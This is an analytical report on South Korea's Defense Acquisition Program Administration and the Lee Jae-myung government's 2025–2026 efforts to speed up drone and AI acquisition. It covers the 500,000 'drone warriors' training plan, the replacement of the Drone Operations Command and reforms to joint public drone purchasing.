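# South Korea's DAPA and defence AI under the Lee Jae-myung government from 2025

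## What DAPA does and what the new government inherited in 2025

The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) is the government agency that runs South Korea's weapons programmes and signs the contracts for them. It also buys the armed forces' other supplies and promotes the domestic arms industry. Since President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025, DAPA and the Ministry of National Defense have tried to bring drones and artificial intelligence into the armed forces faster, including through mass training, a reorganisation of drone units and new purchasing rules. Much of the ambition and most of the obstacles predate Lee's government.

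### The agencies

DAPA opened on 1 January 2006. Until then, according to DAPA, eight institutions shared the work of acquiring weapons, including the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the individual services and a separate procurement agency. The merger was part of a defence reform under President Roh Moo-hyun, according to the Segye Ilbo column *현직 청장들의 잇단 파격 발탁* (김, 2026). DAPA says the merger was intended to improve transparency, efficiency and expertise, with a single specialised agency spending the money under a single law and civilian experts taking part in the main decisions.

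President Yoon Suk-yeol, Lee's predecessor, appointed Seok Jong-geon, a career army officer, to head DAPA in February 2024 (Asia Economy, *Yoon Approves Appointment of Seok Jong-geon as New Defense Acquisition Program Administration Chief*). Under President Lee, Lee Yong-chul (also spelled Yong-cheol) became commissioner, and he spoke at the agency's twentieth anniversary in January 2026 (Financial News, *DAPA Moves to Support Small and Midsize Defense Firms*, 2026). President Lee nominated him as justice minister on 6 November 2026 (Hwang, *DAPA chief tapped as justice minister*, 2026).

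Newcomers easily confuse DAPA with the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Agency for Defense Development. The ministry sets policy and writes the medium-term defence plan; DAPA is an external agency of the ministry, with its own head and staff. The Joint Chiefs decide which equipment the forces require. They kept that power when the ministry replaced its Drone Operations Command in November 2026, according to Bahk's *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (2026). The Agency for Defense Development is the state laboratory, whose researchers work on weapons such as the Cheongung-II air-defence missile. The then defence minister commended the missile's developers in April 2026, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Lower Barriers and Ensure Conditions for Unhindered Research* (2026).

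The bodies meet in the Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee, which has up to 25 members. The defence minister chairs it and the head of DAPA is vice-chair. Other members include officials from the finance, science and industry ministries, the head of the state laboratory, and people recommended by the National Assembly's defence committee. DAPA therefore manages programmes whose purpose the Joint Chiefs have settled, and it brings its main choices to this committee.

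### From request to delivery

The legal basis for all this is the *Defense Acquisition Program Act* (2006), which the National Assembly has amended many times. When President Lee's government took office, a weapon ordinarily went through roughly the following stages.

1. A service, or another body under the defence ministry, proposes a weapon that it needs.
2. The Joint Chiefs deliberate and their chairman decides the requirement. Since May 2018 the chairman has had to hear DAPA's opinion and collect those of outside experts first.
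3. DAPA carries out "prior research". It looks at whether Korean organisations could develop the weapon, how many the forces need and when, what the weapon would cost against its benefits, and what the project would do for domestic industry. The result is a choice between development and purchase. Urgent needs in war, disaster or an overseas deployment can skip this step.
4. The defence ministry checks the requirement and the project against the money likely to be available, a review that the Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) describes. DAPA asks for a place in the medium-term plan, which needs the president's approval, and drafts a yearly budget from that plan. Large projects also need a feasibility study.
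5. For a development project, DAPA selects a lead institute or company and pays for research and prototypes. For a purchase, it invites proposals and must prefer Korean products, turning to foreign ones where domestic supply is difficult.
6. The services and the developers test the weapon under a plan that the defence minister draws up. Developmental tests establish whether a prototype reaches the promised performance, and operational tests whether it suits military use. For purchases the testers normally examine the real article, though in some cases they may rely on the manufacturer's data. The minister then judges whether the weapon has passed.
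7. DAPA signs the contract for production or purchase, monitors quality, and the manufacturer delivers to the service.

By official figures, acquiring a weapon takes more than a decade, but the figures differ. DAPA's website gives 12 years for 2021 and a goal of five years for 2027. In December 2023 the military cited an average of 14 years and promised to halve it, according to Asia Economy's *Rapid Weapon Acquisition Must Not Remain Just Words*. Neither figure is broken down by step, so it is hard to tell where the time goes. Choi, in a Korean journal article, blames planning more than engineering. He writes that the military repeatedly revises its requirements and that different offices carry out their analyses one after another. If Choi is right, cutting reviews would help more than speeding up engineering. The government has since acted on that view. The defence ministry (국방부) notice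 *방위사업법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026) sets out how prior research and verification merge into the decision on the requirement from 1 July 2026.

The long path makes sense for a tank, which stays in service for decades. Its gun, armour and engine change slowly, and a design error found after the factory has tooled up is very expensive to correct, so it is reasonable to settle the specification first and then hold everyone to it. A small drone, by contrast, depends on cameras, radios, batteries and chips that commercial firms replace every year or two, and on software that its makers may need to rewrite whenever an opponent finds a new way to jam it. A drone built to a ten-year-old specification would be obsolete on delivery. *A Study on Establishing a Rapid Acquisition Process for the Military Application* (Jang, 2026) likewise concludes that the system suits large, capital-intensive weapons and fits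 badly with technology that needs constant revision.

The act also slows changes to requirements. Revised requirements go back to the Joint Chiefs unless the changes are minor, as do upgrades that alter an important part of the performance of a weapon already in service. This is a sensible check for tanks, but drone operators may want different radio links after a month of use, and they could have to wait through the process again.

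The K-9 self-propelled howitzer, one of South Korea's best-known weapons, illustrates both halves of the problem. According to Asia Economy, lawmakers complained in 2011 that its computer was a 386 or 486, a generation that schoolchildren had long stopped using. They also found that the army was paying 950,000 won each for 4-gigabyte memory sticks that sold online for a few tens of thousands of won. The military had demanded that capacity before any commercial product offered it, and developing one had delayed the gun. A single newspaper anecdote can't show how typical these problems were, but the complaints concerned electronics, which are most of what matters in a drone.

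### Two parts of the defence budget

South Korea's defence budget has two parts. Force improvement pays for developing and buying weapons, and force maintenance covers pay and running costs. In the 2026 budget, force improvement received 30.3 per cent and force maintenance 69.7 per cent, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*. Personnel alone took 35.9 per cent of the total, more than all weapons programmes together.

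DAPA drafts the force improvement budget, following guidelines from the minister. Training and education fall outside that budget, as does "defence informatization", which covers the forces' information systems. A plan to develop a combat drone and a plan to teach soldiers to fly one can therefore have different funding and different managers. The same applies to AI, which may be part of a weapon or software on a headquarters network. A headline sum for "drones" or "AI" is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the budget it comes from.

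### Plans from before June 2025

The Yoon government had already centred its military reform on AI and uncrewed systems. Its programme, Defense Innovation 4.0, dates from March 2023, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Country Commercial Guide*. The Ministry of National Defense's page *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology* lists computing infrastructure for AI and a quicker process for adopting new technology among the programme's aims.

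According to Yang's *DAPA*, the agency told the National Assembly in October 2022 that within five years it would demonstrate AI-based manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems operate together. Its examples were a K-9 with an uncrewed turret, swarms of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and uncrewed aircraft flying alongside fighters. At the same hearing, it promised to cut acquisition time from 12 years to seven.

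In May 2024, Yoon's presidential office said that it would more than double the number of military drones by 2026 in response to North Korean drones, according to Asia Economy's *Jang Hojin, Director of National Security Office, "Double the Number of Drones by 2026"*. The Lee government inherited that deadline. Yoon's office planned to buy Korean commercial drones quickly, speed up those still in development and spend more. It also planned to raise funding for upgrades to weapons already in service from about 1 per cent of the force improvement budget to about 5 per cent. The upgrade funding drew less notice but more directly addressed the problem with drones, which lose their value quickly without upgrades.

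Faster routes for buying such equipment also existed, at least on paper. In 2020 DAPA began a forerunner of today's rapid pilot project. Companies had six months from signing a contract to deliver a new product for troops to try. By the end of 2022, Asia Economy found, DAPA had selected 30 projects, and suppliers had missed the delivery dates for 16 of them. One was a vertical take-off drone for coastal surveillance that the supplier had not yet developed when the military pressed for delivery. Companies that did deliver had no promise of a further order.

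In a second attempt in 2023, the cabinet approved an amendment that let some projects skip prior research and requirement verification and put commercial technology into weapons within five years (Kim, 2023, *S.Korea to apply private advanced tech to military weapons in 5 years*). Jang, writing in April 2026, found no confirmed case of anyone using the new expedited-requirement route. The rapid pilot project did operate, on about 58 billion won in 2024, roughly a thousandth of that year's defence budget. Its weakness is that the Joint Chiefs decide whether the forces require a product only after a successful trial, so a company can build something that works and then have to wait for the ordinary procedure to begin.

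Jang also surveyed 58 people in July and August 2025, soon after the change of government. About 70 per cent rated the ordinary system's response to fast-moving commercial technology as insufficient or very insufficient, and 94 per cent wanted the procedures improved. Forty-two of the respondents worked in industry and stood to gain from easier contracts, so the survey is better evidence of what suppliers disliked than of how well the forces were equipped. Respondents' most common complaint about the rapid pilot project was the lack of a link to mass production, which fits the record of the earlier scheme.

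DAPA was working on one more change when Yoon's term ended early. Under the existing rules, a company could not bid until the military had asked for a technology. In March 2025 the agency held a briefing on letting companies propose systems themselves, according to The Defense Post's *S. Korea Eyes Faster Weapons Deployment With Bottom-Up Approach*. Industry reportedly liked the idea, though there were some worries about whether the later bidding would be fair.

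### The attempt to move DAPA's research

In October 2024 the Yoon government proposed shrinking DAPA. Asia Economy reported a plan to transfer six departments with 81 staff to the defence ministry, along with about 1.35 trillion won in annual funding. Research into core technologies made up 991 billion won of that. A new second vice-minister would oversee the work, and the ministry would supervise the Agency for Defense Development directly. The plan would also merge three institutes with overlapping functions.

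The opposition Democratic Party, whose votes the bill needed, objected. One of its lawmakers, Boo Seung-chan, argued that research on core technologies and weapons development belonged together. Another, Ahn Gyu-back, said the transfer went against DAPA's founding purpose. Less than a year later, Ahn became head of the ministry that would have gained the staff and money.

The transfer had not happened by the time the government changed. *2025년 국방핵심기술 과제공모 안내* (2025), a notice from the science university UNIST, reproduces a call for core-technology research that opened on 1 May 2025 and still named DAPA as the responsible agency. Under Ahn, the ministry took a smaller step and created an assistant minister for AI and advanced technology. 국방부's draft decree, *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안* (2026), would give this official a seat on the acquisition committee.

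### Fewer soldiers and a civilian minister

South Korea relies on conscripting young men and is running short of them. Active-duty strength fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to about 450,000 in July 2025, and the number of 20-year-old men dropped by around 30 per cent over the same period. No minister could reverse this decline within a term, because nearly all the men who will turn 20 in the next two decades have already been born. The shortage strengthens the case for machines that can watch a border or carry supplies, but drones still require pilots and technicians, and conscripts leave the army after 18 months.

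The new government also inherited the aftermath of martial law, which Yoon declared in December 2024, sending hundreds of armed troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. By June 2025 he had lost office and faced rebellion charges, and his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, was among several ex-officials on trial, as Newsday (2025) reported. Lee had promised during his campaign to appoint a defence minister with a civilian background. On 23 June he nominated Ahn, a five-term lawmaker who had served on the Assembly's defence committee and chaired its inquiry into the martial law decree. Ahn was the first defence minister since the coup of 1961 who had not come from the military.

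The president's chief of staff said Ahn's first task was "overseeing the transformation of the military after its mobilization in martial law". Ahn became known for a drone policy that began within weeks of his arrival in July 2025. *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers* (Bahk, 2026) describes it as drone training for all 500,000 service members. Ahn left before the policy was finished. *64년을 기다린 문민장관, 425일 만에 쓸쓸한 퇴장* (오, 2026) records that he handed the ministry to Kang Shin-chul on 22 September 2026, after 425 days.

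## September 2025 to November 2026: training 500,000 drone operators and reorganising drone units

On 4 September 2025, about six weeks after becoming defence minister, Ahn said the armed forces would train 500,000 "drone warriors". He announced the plan at the Army's 36th Infantry Division in Wonju, Gangwon Province. Every service member would have the chance to earn a piloting credential and practise flying, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korean military to boost unmanned capabilities by training 500,000 ‘drone warriors’*.

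The division became the first unit dedicated to testing small drones and defences against them. It had flown drones for security at the 2024 Winter Youth Olympics and can test equipment in towns and mountains, according to Asia Business Daily's *Training 500,000 Drone Warriors... First Drone Demonstration Unit Designated*. The ministry planned trials in each service later in 2025 and budgeted for drones, instruction and facilities.

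Ahn promoted the plan as a source of jobs as well as military strength. He said conscripts would leave the forces with a skill they could use in civilian work, and orders for Korean-made drones would help the domestic industry. He compared the plan to the computer training that President Kim Dae-jung's government gave soldiers in the late 1990s, which he credited with helping to make South Korea an IT power. The comparison is generous, since far fewer employers need drone pilots than need workers with computer skills.

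On 20 November 2025, Ahn visited the 35th Infantry Division's recruit battalion and told staff to treat drones as "a second personal weapon" and to make recruit training the foundation of the plan, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Minister inspects the site of the 35th Division Recruit Training Battalion* (2025). Recruit training reaches every conscript, but the course is short and already full of marching and shooting. Most flying practice would have to come later, in ordinary units, which would need their own drones and instructors.

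The plan then became part of a wider drone policy, which the ministry published on 26 June 2026. Besides training, the policy covered new drones and counter-drone weapons, support for industry and a reorganisation of drone units. An official said the goal was for every service member to operate drones "just as they use personal firearms" (Bahk, 2026, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*).

### People, training drones and combat drones

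The ministry plans to buy about 60,000 small drones by 2029 to train the 500,000 operators, including about 11,000 drones in 2026. Separately, it plans to acquire more than 20,000 expendable drones for combat by 2030, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *South Korea to Acquire 20,000 Low-Cost Systems* (2026).

At the June briefing, Ahn said the military would produce 110,000 drones by 2029, but the ministry later corrected this to about 60,000, according to Shim and Kim (2026) in *South Korea says it will train 500,000 ‘drone warriors’*. Two months earlier, the Army had given a total of about 50,000 by 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles*. Both the Army and the ministry described their totals as enough for one drone per squad. That roughly fits the ministry's figure, since 60,000 drones for 500,000 people is one for about every eight.

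It is less clear what the 500,000 figure refers to. The ministry official told reporters that it "represents the size of the military", but the active-duty force was already smaller, at about 450,000. The ministry also uses 500,000 for the total defence workforce it wants in 2040, which would include civilian staff and standing reservists (송, 2026, *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*).

Whatever the exact total, the military has to keep training new soldiers as trained ones leave. About 60 per cent of its members are rank-and-file soldiers, according to 송, which would be about 270,000 people in a force of 450,000. If they serve about 18 months each, roughly 180,000 leave and are replaced every year. Keeping the whole force trained would mean teaching about 180,000 beginners a year. The target would be much easier to meet if it counted everyone who had ever taken a course. That total could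 pass 500,000 within three years, but many of those people would have left the military by then.

The training drones are cheap. The ministry's first request for 2026 was 20.5 billion won, which Militarnyi's *South Korea to Train 500,000 Drone Operators*, citing the Chosun Daily, gives as the value of 11,000 drones, or about 1.9 million won (roughly $1,340) each. But The Korea Herald reported that the money would also pay for facilities and instruction, in which case the drones should cost less.

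In December 2025 the National Assembly raised the sum to 33 billion won, according to *South Korea’s 500,000 Drone Warriors Will Be a Hollow Force* (Jung, 2026). That would be 3 million won per drone, but this sum, like the earlier one, also covers instructors and training facilities, so both per-drone figures are better read as upper limits than as prices.

It is unclear how much of this the forces had received by early December 2026. The figures of 11,000 drones for 2026 and 60,000 for 2029 are purchasing targets, not evidence of deliveries. In 2025 the military had only about 1,100 such drones, according to Militarnyi. By April 2026 the Army had a working drone training centre and a facility it calls the Innovation LAB. Official statements about the plan don't establish how many instructors have qualified or how many soldiers have completed a course, and they don't define the flying hours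 or the test required to become a drone warrior.

### Korean motors and batteries

When Ahn announced the plan, the ministry said the training drones would contain Korean-made core components, such as motors and batteries. In June 2026, Ahn said the military would rely on "100%" domestically produced components rather than Chinese parts because of security concerns, Shim and Kim reported.

These requirements differ because a small drone also contains a camera, a radio, a flight controller (the circuit board that keeps it stable) and many smaller electronic parts. A rule for core components would let manufacturers import some of these, while a rule for all components would not. The narrower rule is probably the better guide to what the ministry will buy, because Korean industry would struggle to meet even that.

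Nearly nine in ten small commercial drones in South Korea come from abroad, mostly from China, according to government figures that Jung cites. South Korea has few suppliers of the lithium polymer cells, lightweight motors and flight controllers that small drones use, although it has some of the world's largest battery makers, including Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution. American manufacturers have a similar problem. Jung writes that, as of late 2025, most of the drones the Pentagon had cleared for military purchase still used motors from China.

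The planned orders are large for such a small industry. If the ministry receives 11,000 drones in 2026, it will need about 16,000 a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach 60,000. Steady orders might persuade companies to build the missing factories, and the ministry is counting on this. It also plans to work with the transport and industry ministries to standardise batteries and other key components (Jeon, 2026, *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*). Standard batteries would let a supplier sell one product to several drone makers, which would make it less risky to invest in a production line.

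The ministry has a good reason to accept some delay, because China could stop selling parts in a crisis. Jung estimates that if China restricted motors and batteries, replacing lost drones would take months instead of weeks, and prices would rise severalfold. Delays and higher prices would matter less for training than for a war, but the same suppliers would probably be needed for both.

### Who will teach the conscripts?

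Jung's main objection is to what he calls a "hollow force", one with many nominal operators but too few experienced sergeants to train and lead them. He accepts that money and time could fix the shortage of parts. Jung served in the South Korean army's air defences and discloses a commercial interest in the subject, as co-founder of a company that tests defences against drones.

According to his figures, the Army filled 95 per cent of its openings for non-commissioned officers (the sergeants who run daily training and lead small units) in 2020, but only 42 per cent, or 3,400 of 8,100, in 2024. Over the same period, the number leaving voluntarily before they qualified for retirement rose from 1,147 to 2,480. Junior officers are also in short supply. Applications to the university reserve officer programme, their main source, fell from about 16,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 in 2023.

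Shorter service could make this worse. President Lee has called for a system in which some conscripts would serve about ten months instead of 18, while others would sign up for a 36-month track in skilled combat jobs. Jung argues that most serious drone instruction would then fall to the longer-serving group. The military would therefore need more skilled recruits for the kind of career it already struggles to fill.

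In Ukraine, the obvious model for fast training, a motivated student could learn to fly a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers by live video from its camera, in about 30 days. But many of Ukraine's instructors are volunteers teaching in wartime, its manufacturers have relied on Chinese parts, and emergency rules let civilian schools train soldiers on military equipment. South Korea has none of these conditions. Enrique Dans makes much the same comparison in CEPA's *South Korean Drone Warriors Take Flight* and also names instructors, non-Chinese parts and slow procurement as bottlenecks.

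Civilian pilots cannot simply stand in for trained military operators. More than 127,000 South Koreans held one of the upper three classes of civilian drone certificate at the end of 2023. According to Jung, the test for the top class uses heavy drones that rely on satellite positioning and hover when the pilot lets go of the controls. A first-person-view drone falls when the pilot lets go. This complicates Ahn's promise of a career after discharge, because the certificate most useful to a farm or survey company may do little to prepare a soldier for combat, and combat training may do little to prepare a soldier for those jobs.

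Jung's case is strongest if every drone warrior has to be a combat pilot. He doesn't estimate how many instructors the plan would need, and the number depends heavily on what they would have to teach. A course of a few days on a stable training drone requires far fewer instructors than a month of first-person-view flying. Jung says 500,000 conscripts who could recognise and report an incoming drone would be of real value to air defence, but he complains that the government promised more than this.

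The Army had answered similar doubts in April, shortly before his article appeared. Lee Kyung-jin, its policy chief, said that the 500,000 referred to the whole military and that the Army already had its training centre. He added that there would be no separate drone branch, but that infantry soldiers, tank crews and others could earn a special qualification while staying in their own trade. Asia Business Daily reported that he also called 500,000 "a conceptual and policy term" that included the benefits to start-ups and civilian careers. Such a broad definition makes the target easier to defend but much harder to check.

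To ease the shortage of experienced staff in the longer term, the ministry wants officers and non-commissioned officers to make up 63 per cent of the forces by 2040, up from 40 per cent, according to 송. Part of that rise would happen automatically as conscript numbers fell. The rest would depend on recruiting and keeping the kind of staff who are now leaving. The ministry has not yet fixed the staffing numbers.

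In October 2026, the Army held a large exercise at Yangpyeong in which reconnaissance drones found targets for mortars and attack drones. Army leaders said afterwards that they still had to solve a shortage of operators (Bahk, 2026, *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*). The Army's critics agree that it has too few operators.

### The end of the Drone Operations Command

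The ministry also broke up its specialist drone unit, the Drone Operations Command, while it was trying to spread drone skills through the forces. The Yoon government had set up the command in 2023 because it wanted a joint unit that could respond to incursions like that of 26 December 2022, when North Korean drones crossed the border. The draft decree *드론작전사령부령안* (2023) placed the command directly under the defence minister and gave it a mission covering reconnaissance, strikes, psychological operations and electronic warfare. In practice, the services flew most of the reconnaissance drones and the command concentrated on strikes.

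Investigators looking into Yoon's martial law then examined whether the command had flown drones over Pyongyang without authorisation in October 2024, two months before the decree. Prosecutors said the operation was meant to create a justification for martial law, and in June 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison over the operation. According to Shim and Kim, Lee's government dismantled the command "in the fallout from those allegations".

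The ministry itself gave military reasons for disbanding the command. *Drone command should disband* (Hwang, 2026) reported that an advisory committee had recommended the move in January 2026. When the ministry adopted the idea in June, officials pointed to Ukraine, which had begun with dedicated drone units and gradually moved drones into its divisions, brigades and battalions. They argued that each service needs different drones and uses them differently. In November an official added that drone strikes work better when combined with artillery and aircraft, and that defences against drones should be part of the existing air-defence system.

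This argument is persuasive and fits the training plan. If every squad is to have someone who can fly a drone, it makes little sense to keep attack drones in a separate headquarters. But Ukraine's example alone can't explain the timing, because Ukraine's army was already spreading drones through its units when the command was under political pressure in South Korea. The scandal and the military case both supported the same change, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

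The new Defense Drone Agency began work on 1 November 2026 at the old command's base in Pocheon, north of Seoul. It has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the former headquarters. The command's operational units and equipment are moving to the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps, so the cut in headquarters staff does not necessarily mean fewer drone crews. Each service will handle both reconnaissance and strikes, and the Joint Chiefs will fit these into wider operations. The June plan had also included the Navy among the services that would carry out strikes with their own drones.

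The agency reviews the services' requests for overlap, works on common standards and helps to test equipment. It has no combat units, and DAPA still signs the contracts. According to Bahk, officers of major's rank and above make up more than half of its staff, up from 17 per cent at the command. That 17 per cent was about 48 of the command's 280 people, so the agency has kept roughly the same number of senior officers and cut mostly junior staff. The command's last head, Major General Kim Deuk-bong, became the agency's first chief.

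Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, a research group, told Bahk that giving drones to the services made military sense, but he doubted that the military understood modern drone warfare well enough to benefit. He pointed to armoured vehicles in exercises whose protective cages barely covered their roofs. He said crews in Ukraine enclose whole vehicles and still lose them.

Oh (2026), in *드론본부가 '옥상옥' 되는 순간, 드론전은 진다*, warns that the agency could be one more office without the power to decide anything, and notes that the ministry reported almost no costs for the change beyond a new sign and some office alterations. If the Army and the Marines ask for two slightly different drones, the agency can recommend a single model, but the Joint Chiefs decide. Its influence will depend on whether they usually take its advice.

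### A new minister

On 30 August 2026, before the agency opened, the president's office named Kang Shin-chul to replace Ahn. Ahn faced allegations that he had deserted during his conscript service, and a series of security lapses had added to the pressure. A petition for his impeachment had collected 330,000 signatures, according to Financial News' *Defense Minister’s Dramatic Comeback as a Four-Star General in a Shake-Up* (2026). The reasons given for his departure did not include the drone plan.

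Kang is a retired four-star general, so his appointment ended the brief return to civilian leadership. He had been director of operations at the Joint Chiefs and deputy commander of the combined South Korean and American forces, and was ambassador to Saudi Arabia when nominated. President Lee approved the appointment on 22 September, according to Yonhap's *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees* (2026).

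Kang's early statements were more general than Ahn's. In his opening remarks at his confirmation hearing, he promised reform and closer cooperation between the services, and said that "the power to understand people" would dominate the battlefield in future wars involving AI (Kim Min-ji, 2026, *강신철 "한미동맹 결속 아래 '승리하는 국군' 만들 것"*). When he took office, he stressed that victory would be the ministry's strategy and policy (Oh, 2026, *강신철 국방장관 취임… "승리가 전략이고 정책"*). Neither report has him mentioning the 500,000 drone warriors.

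When the new agency opened, the ministry still planned to train service members and to acquire 20,000 drones by 2030, according to Kwon (2026), *계엄 명분 ‘평양 무인기’ 드작사 해체…한국군 드론전 어떻게 바뀌나*. Kang has kept the main parts of the policy, though he has been slower than Ahn to endorse its slogan.

Kang's most specific commitment so far concerns reservists. On 27 November 2026 he visited the Army's 72nd Infantry Division, which is running a trial company equipped with drones and robots. The ministry selects civilians with drone expertise as standing reservists, who train with the unit in peacetime. It plans to have ten such reserve units in 2027 and 100 by 2030, equipped as well as active units, according to 전 (2026), in *“드론 전문가 예비군으로”…국방부, 예비군 드론봇부대 100개 만든다*. The ministry also wants 50,000 standing reservists of all kinds by 2040. Kang told trainees that a skilled, combat-ready reserve was now a core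 part of the military.

This differs from Ahn's plan because it starts with people who can already fly and doesn't lose them after 18 months. It could ease the instructor shortage if some of the reservists also taught conscripts, although the ministry has not announced that they will. Many reservists would still need to learn combat flying, for the reasons Jung gives. The existing effort is small. One reserve training battalion in Gimhae selects about 80 reservists a year for instruction on attack and other drones, according to Yang's *Reservists Are Already Undergoing Drone Warfare Training*.

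## How DAPA is changing the purchase of drones and AI in 2026

The drone policy of 26 June 2026 covered combat equipment as well as training. The defence ministry wants cheap reconnaissance and strike drones, a long-range attack drone, AI-controlled swarms and defences against enemy drones. DAPA would have to buy them under rules that suit tanks and ships, so it and the ministry are also trying to change the rules. As of early December 2026, most of those changes were still plans.

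### What the ministry wants to buy

The largest order is for more than 20,000 expendable drones by 2030. They include short-range reconnaissance drones and small loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and are destroyed when they hit it. If deliveries begin in 2027, the order will require about 5,000 drones a year, on top of the roughly 16,000 training drones the ministry needs each year until 2029.

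Jeon reports that the ministry also plans to develop standard munitions for drones to carry. A small company that can build a good airframe may be unable to develop a warhead, so a standard one would let more companies compete for strike drone contracts. The ministry would also open military training grounds to civilian users.

K-LUCAS is a planned South Korean long-range loitering munition for strategic strikes and the suppression of air defences, which means attacking radars and missile launchers so that other aircraft can get through. The ministry wants to speed up its development by simplifying the requirements where possible, an official told Bahk. Press reports of the June announcement name no developer and give no range or delivery date, so it is unclear how much time the ministry expects to save. The two uses may also require different designs, because a drone that hunts mobile radars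 needs better sensors and software than one that flies to fixed coordinates.

The policy is even vaguer about swarms, groups of drones that use AI to coordinate their movements so that an operator doesn't have to steer each one. The ministry calls them a next-generation capability and plans to acquire them alongside the simpler drones.

From 2027, the ministry plans to put counter-drone systems in front-line areas near the North Korean border, starting with commercially proven products. Lasers, high-power microwave weapons (which damage a drone's electronics) and low-cost interceptor drones would follow in the medium to long term, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The later date for interceptor drones is odd, because they share much of their technology with the small drones that the ministry wants quickly and are much easier to develop than lasers or microwave weapons.

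### Who does what

The services request drones, the Defense Drone Agency removes overlaps and supports testing, the Joint Chiefs settle the requirements, and DAPA buys.

DAPA can shorten a tender or combine two orders, but it can't decide on its own to buy a simpler drone than the Joint Chiefs have asked for, so faster purchasing doesn't depend on DAPA alone.

### One purchase for many public bodies

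South Korea has about 600 drone manufacturers, most with annual sales of no more than 170 million won (roughly $120,000), according to *앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다* (정, 2026). Many only assemble Chinese parts. Public bodies order drones separately and in small numbers, so companies have little reason to invest in a production line.

On 4 June 2026, the government adopted a strategy to create about 2 trillion won of public demand for drones and counter-drone equipment over five years. It plans to divide its orders into a pilot batch, a first batch and follow-on batches, so that companies know what orders to expect up to 2030. The total averages 400 billion won a year. Split evenly among the 600 companies, that would be about 670 million won each, roughly four times what most of them now sell. But large orders for a few models would go to a few companies, so the strategy is more likely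 to produce fewer, larger manufacturers than to rescue all 600.

DAPA presented its part of the strategy at an industry forum on 23 June (최 2026, *방사청, 드론·대드론 공공수요 통합획득 추진*). Jeong Ki-young, who heads DAPA's future forces programmes, said the main aim was to buy a few models in large numbers instead of many models in small numbers. Under the plan, public bodies send their requests to the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which works for the prime minister. DAPA reviews the technology and selects the requests it can combine. A new national drone committee then makes the final decision, but the National Assembly must amend the Drone Act before the committee can be set up.

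The plan also changes how buyers describe what they want. Cho Jun-hyun, who leads DAPA's joint-purchase team, said combining orders would be almost impossible if every buyer insisted on exact specifications. Buyers would instead describe a mission, such as patrolling five square kilometres for an hour, or give a range, such as a flight time of 20 to 40 minutes. One model could then satisfy several buyers, and a manufacturer could improve it without breaking the terms of the order.

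However, looser requirements could make an existing problem worse. Hwang In-seong of the Korea Aerospace Research Institute complained in August that lowest-bid rules let cheap products dominate public drone purchases, according to Financial News' *K-drone ecosystem needs to be revitalized...technology-focused support is urgently needed* (2026). If nearly every drone can meet a broad requirement, the cheapest will win unless DAPA also scores quality.

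DAPA has excluded from the joint purchase drones that need high security or have a specialised function, such as suicide drones, so it should mainly benefit training and ordinary surveillance drones. The strike drones among the 20,000 would benefit indirectly if larger civilian orders made Korean motors and batteries cheaper.

DAPA gave itself until September 2026 to settle the project's direction and sign agreements with the buying bodies. Joint purchases are due to start in 2027. DAPA doesn't appear to have announced that it met the September deadline, so it is unclear whether the purchases will start on time.

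### A law for technology that changes quickly

On 5 August 2026, DAPA told President Lee that it was seeking an Act on Defense Advanced Capabilities Projects to bring in advanced weapons faster, according to Kim (2026), in *"Korea's Defense Industry Is Irreplaceable" Declaration*. The main idea, which a ministry official described to Bahk in June, is to give troops equipment before it meets every final requirement and have its makers keep upgrading it based on the troops' experience.

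The ministry also announced legislation that would let the military test commercial products under military conditions and bring them into service through a shorter certification process. At the June forum, Cho referred to a law on advanced technology that would let developers repeatedly test and revise their products with users. All these statements seem to concern the same bill, though officials have not used a consistent name for it.

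A new law might not be enough, since officials apparently did not use the expedited route of 2023. They have good reason to be cautious, because after a failure it is easier to defend an official who followed the long procedure than one who skipped half of it. The new act would probably need to both allow fast purchases and establish who is responsible when one goes wrong.

The ministry was still pursuing the legislation on 2 November, according to Bahk, and there was no sign by early December that the National Assembly had passed it. DAPA can't use the new procedure until the legislation passes.

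### More rapid pilot projects

DAPA also told the president that it would expand its rapid pilot projects, which are early trials of new technology with troops. In *Policy Suggestion for Institutional Development of Rapid Demonstration Program*, Seok, Park and Choi (2025) explain how these projects have changed since DAPA began the forerunner scheme in 2020. All three work at the state institute that runs many of the projects.

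The original scheme bought finished products, while a parallel one paid for prototypes that took up to two years to develop. DAPA merged the rules in 2023, and since 2024 it has funded only development. Seok and colleagues say the purchases were dropped because few products could meet the six-month delivery limit and lawmakers complained that few trials led to an approved requirement. An older programme, begun in 2008, had the same weakness, and critics accused it of wasting tens of billions of won.

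More pilot projects would therefore help a company with a promising prototype, but they wouldn't give the Army a quick way to buy a drone already on sale. They would also leave the old problem in place unless the Joint Chiefs agreed to decide promptly on anything that passes its trial.

Who runs a project affects how well the government can protect its money. Since May 2023, the services have been allowed to run their own pilot projects, and the Army was preparing its first in 2025. The institute uses research agreements, under which a company can receive money before it finishes the work. If a company breaks an agreement, DAPA can exclude it from defence research, recover the funds and impose a penalty of up to five times any money the company misused.

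The services must use ordinary contracts, under which payment normally depends on the company doing what it promised. They can cancel a contract, keep the deposit or bar the company from bidding. But Seok and colleagues doubt that the services could use the defence contracting rules to recover money from a company that submitted false costs. It would be sensible to close this gap before giving the services many more projects.

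### A Korean list of approved drones

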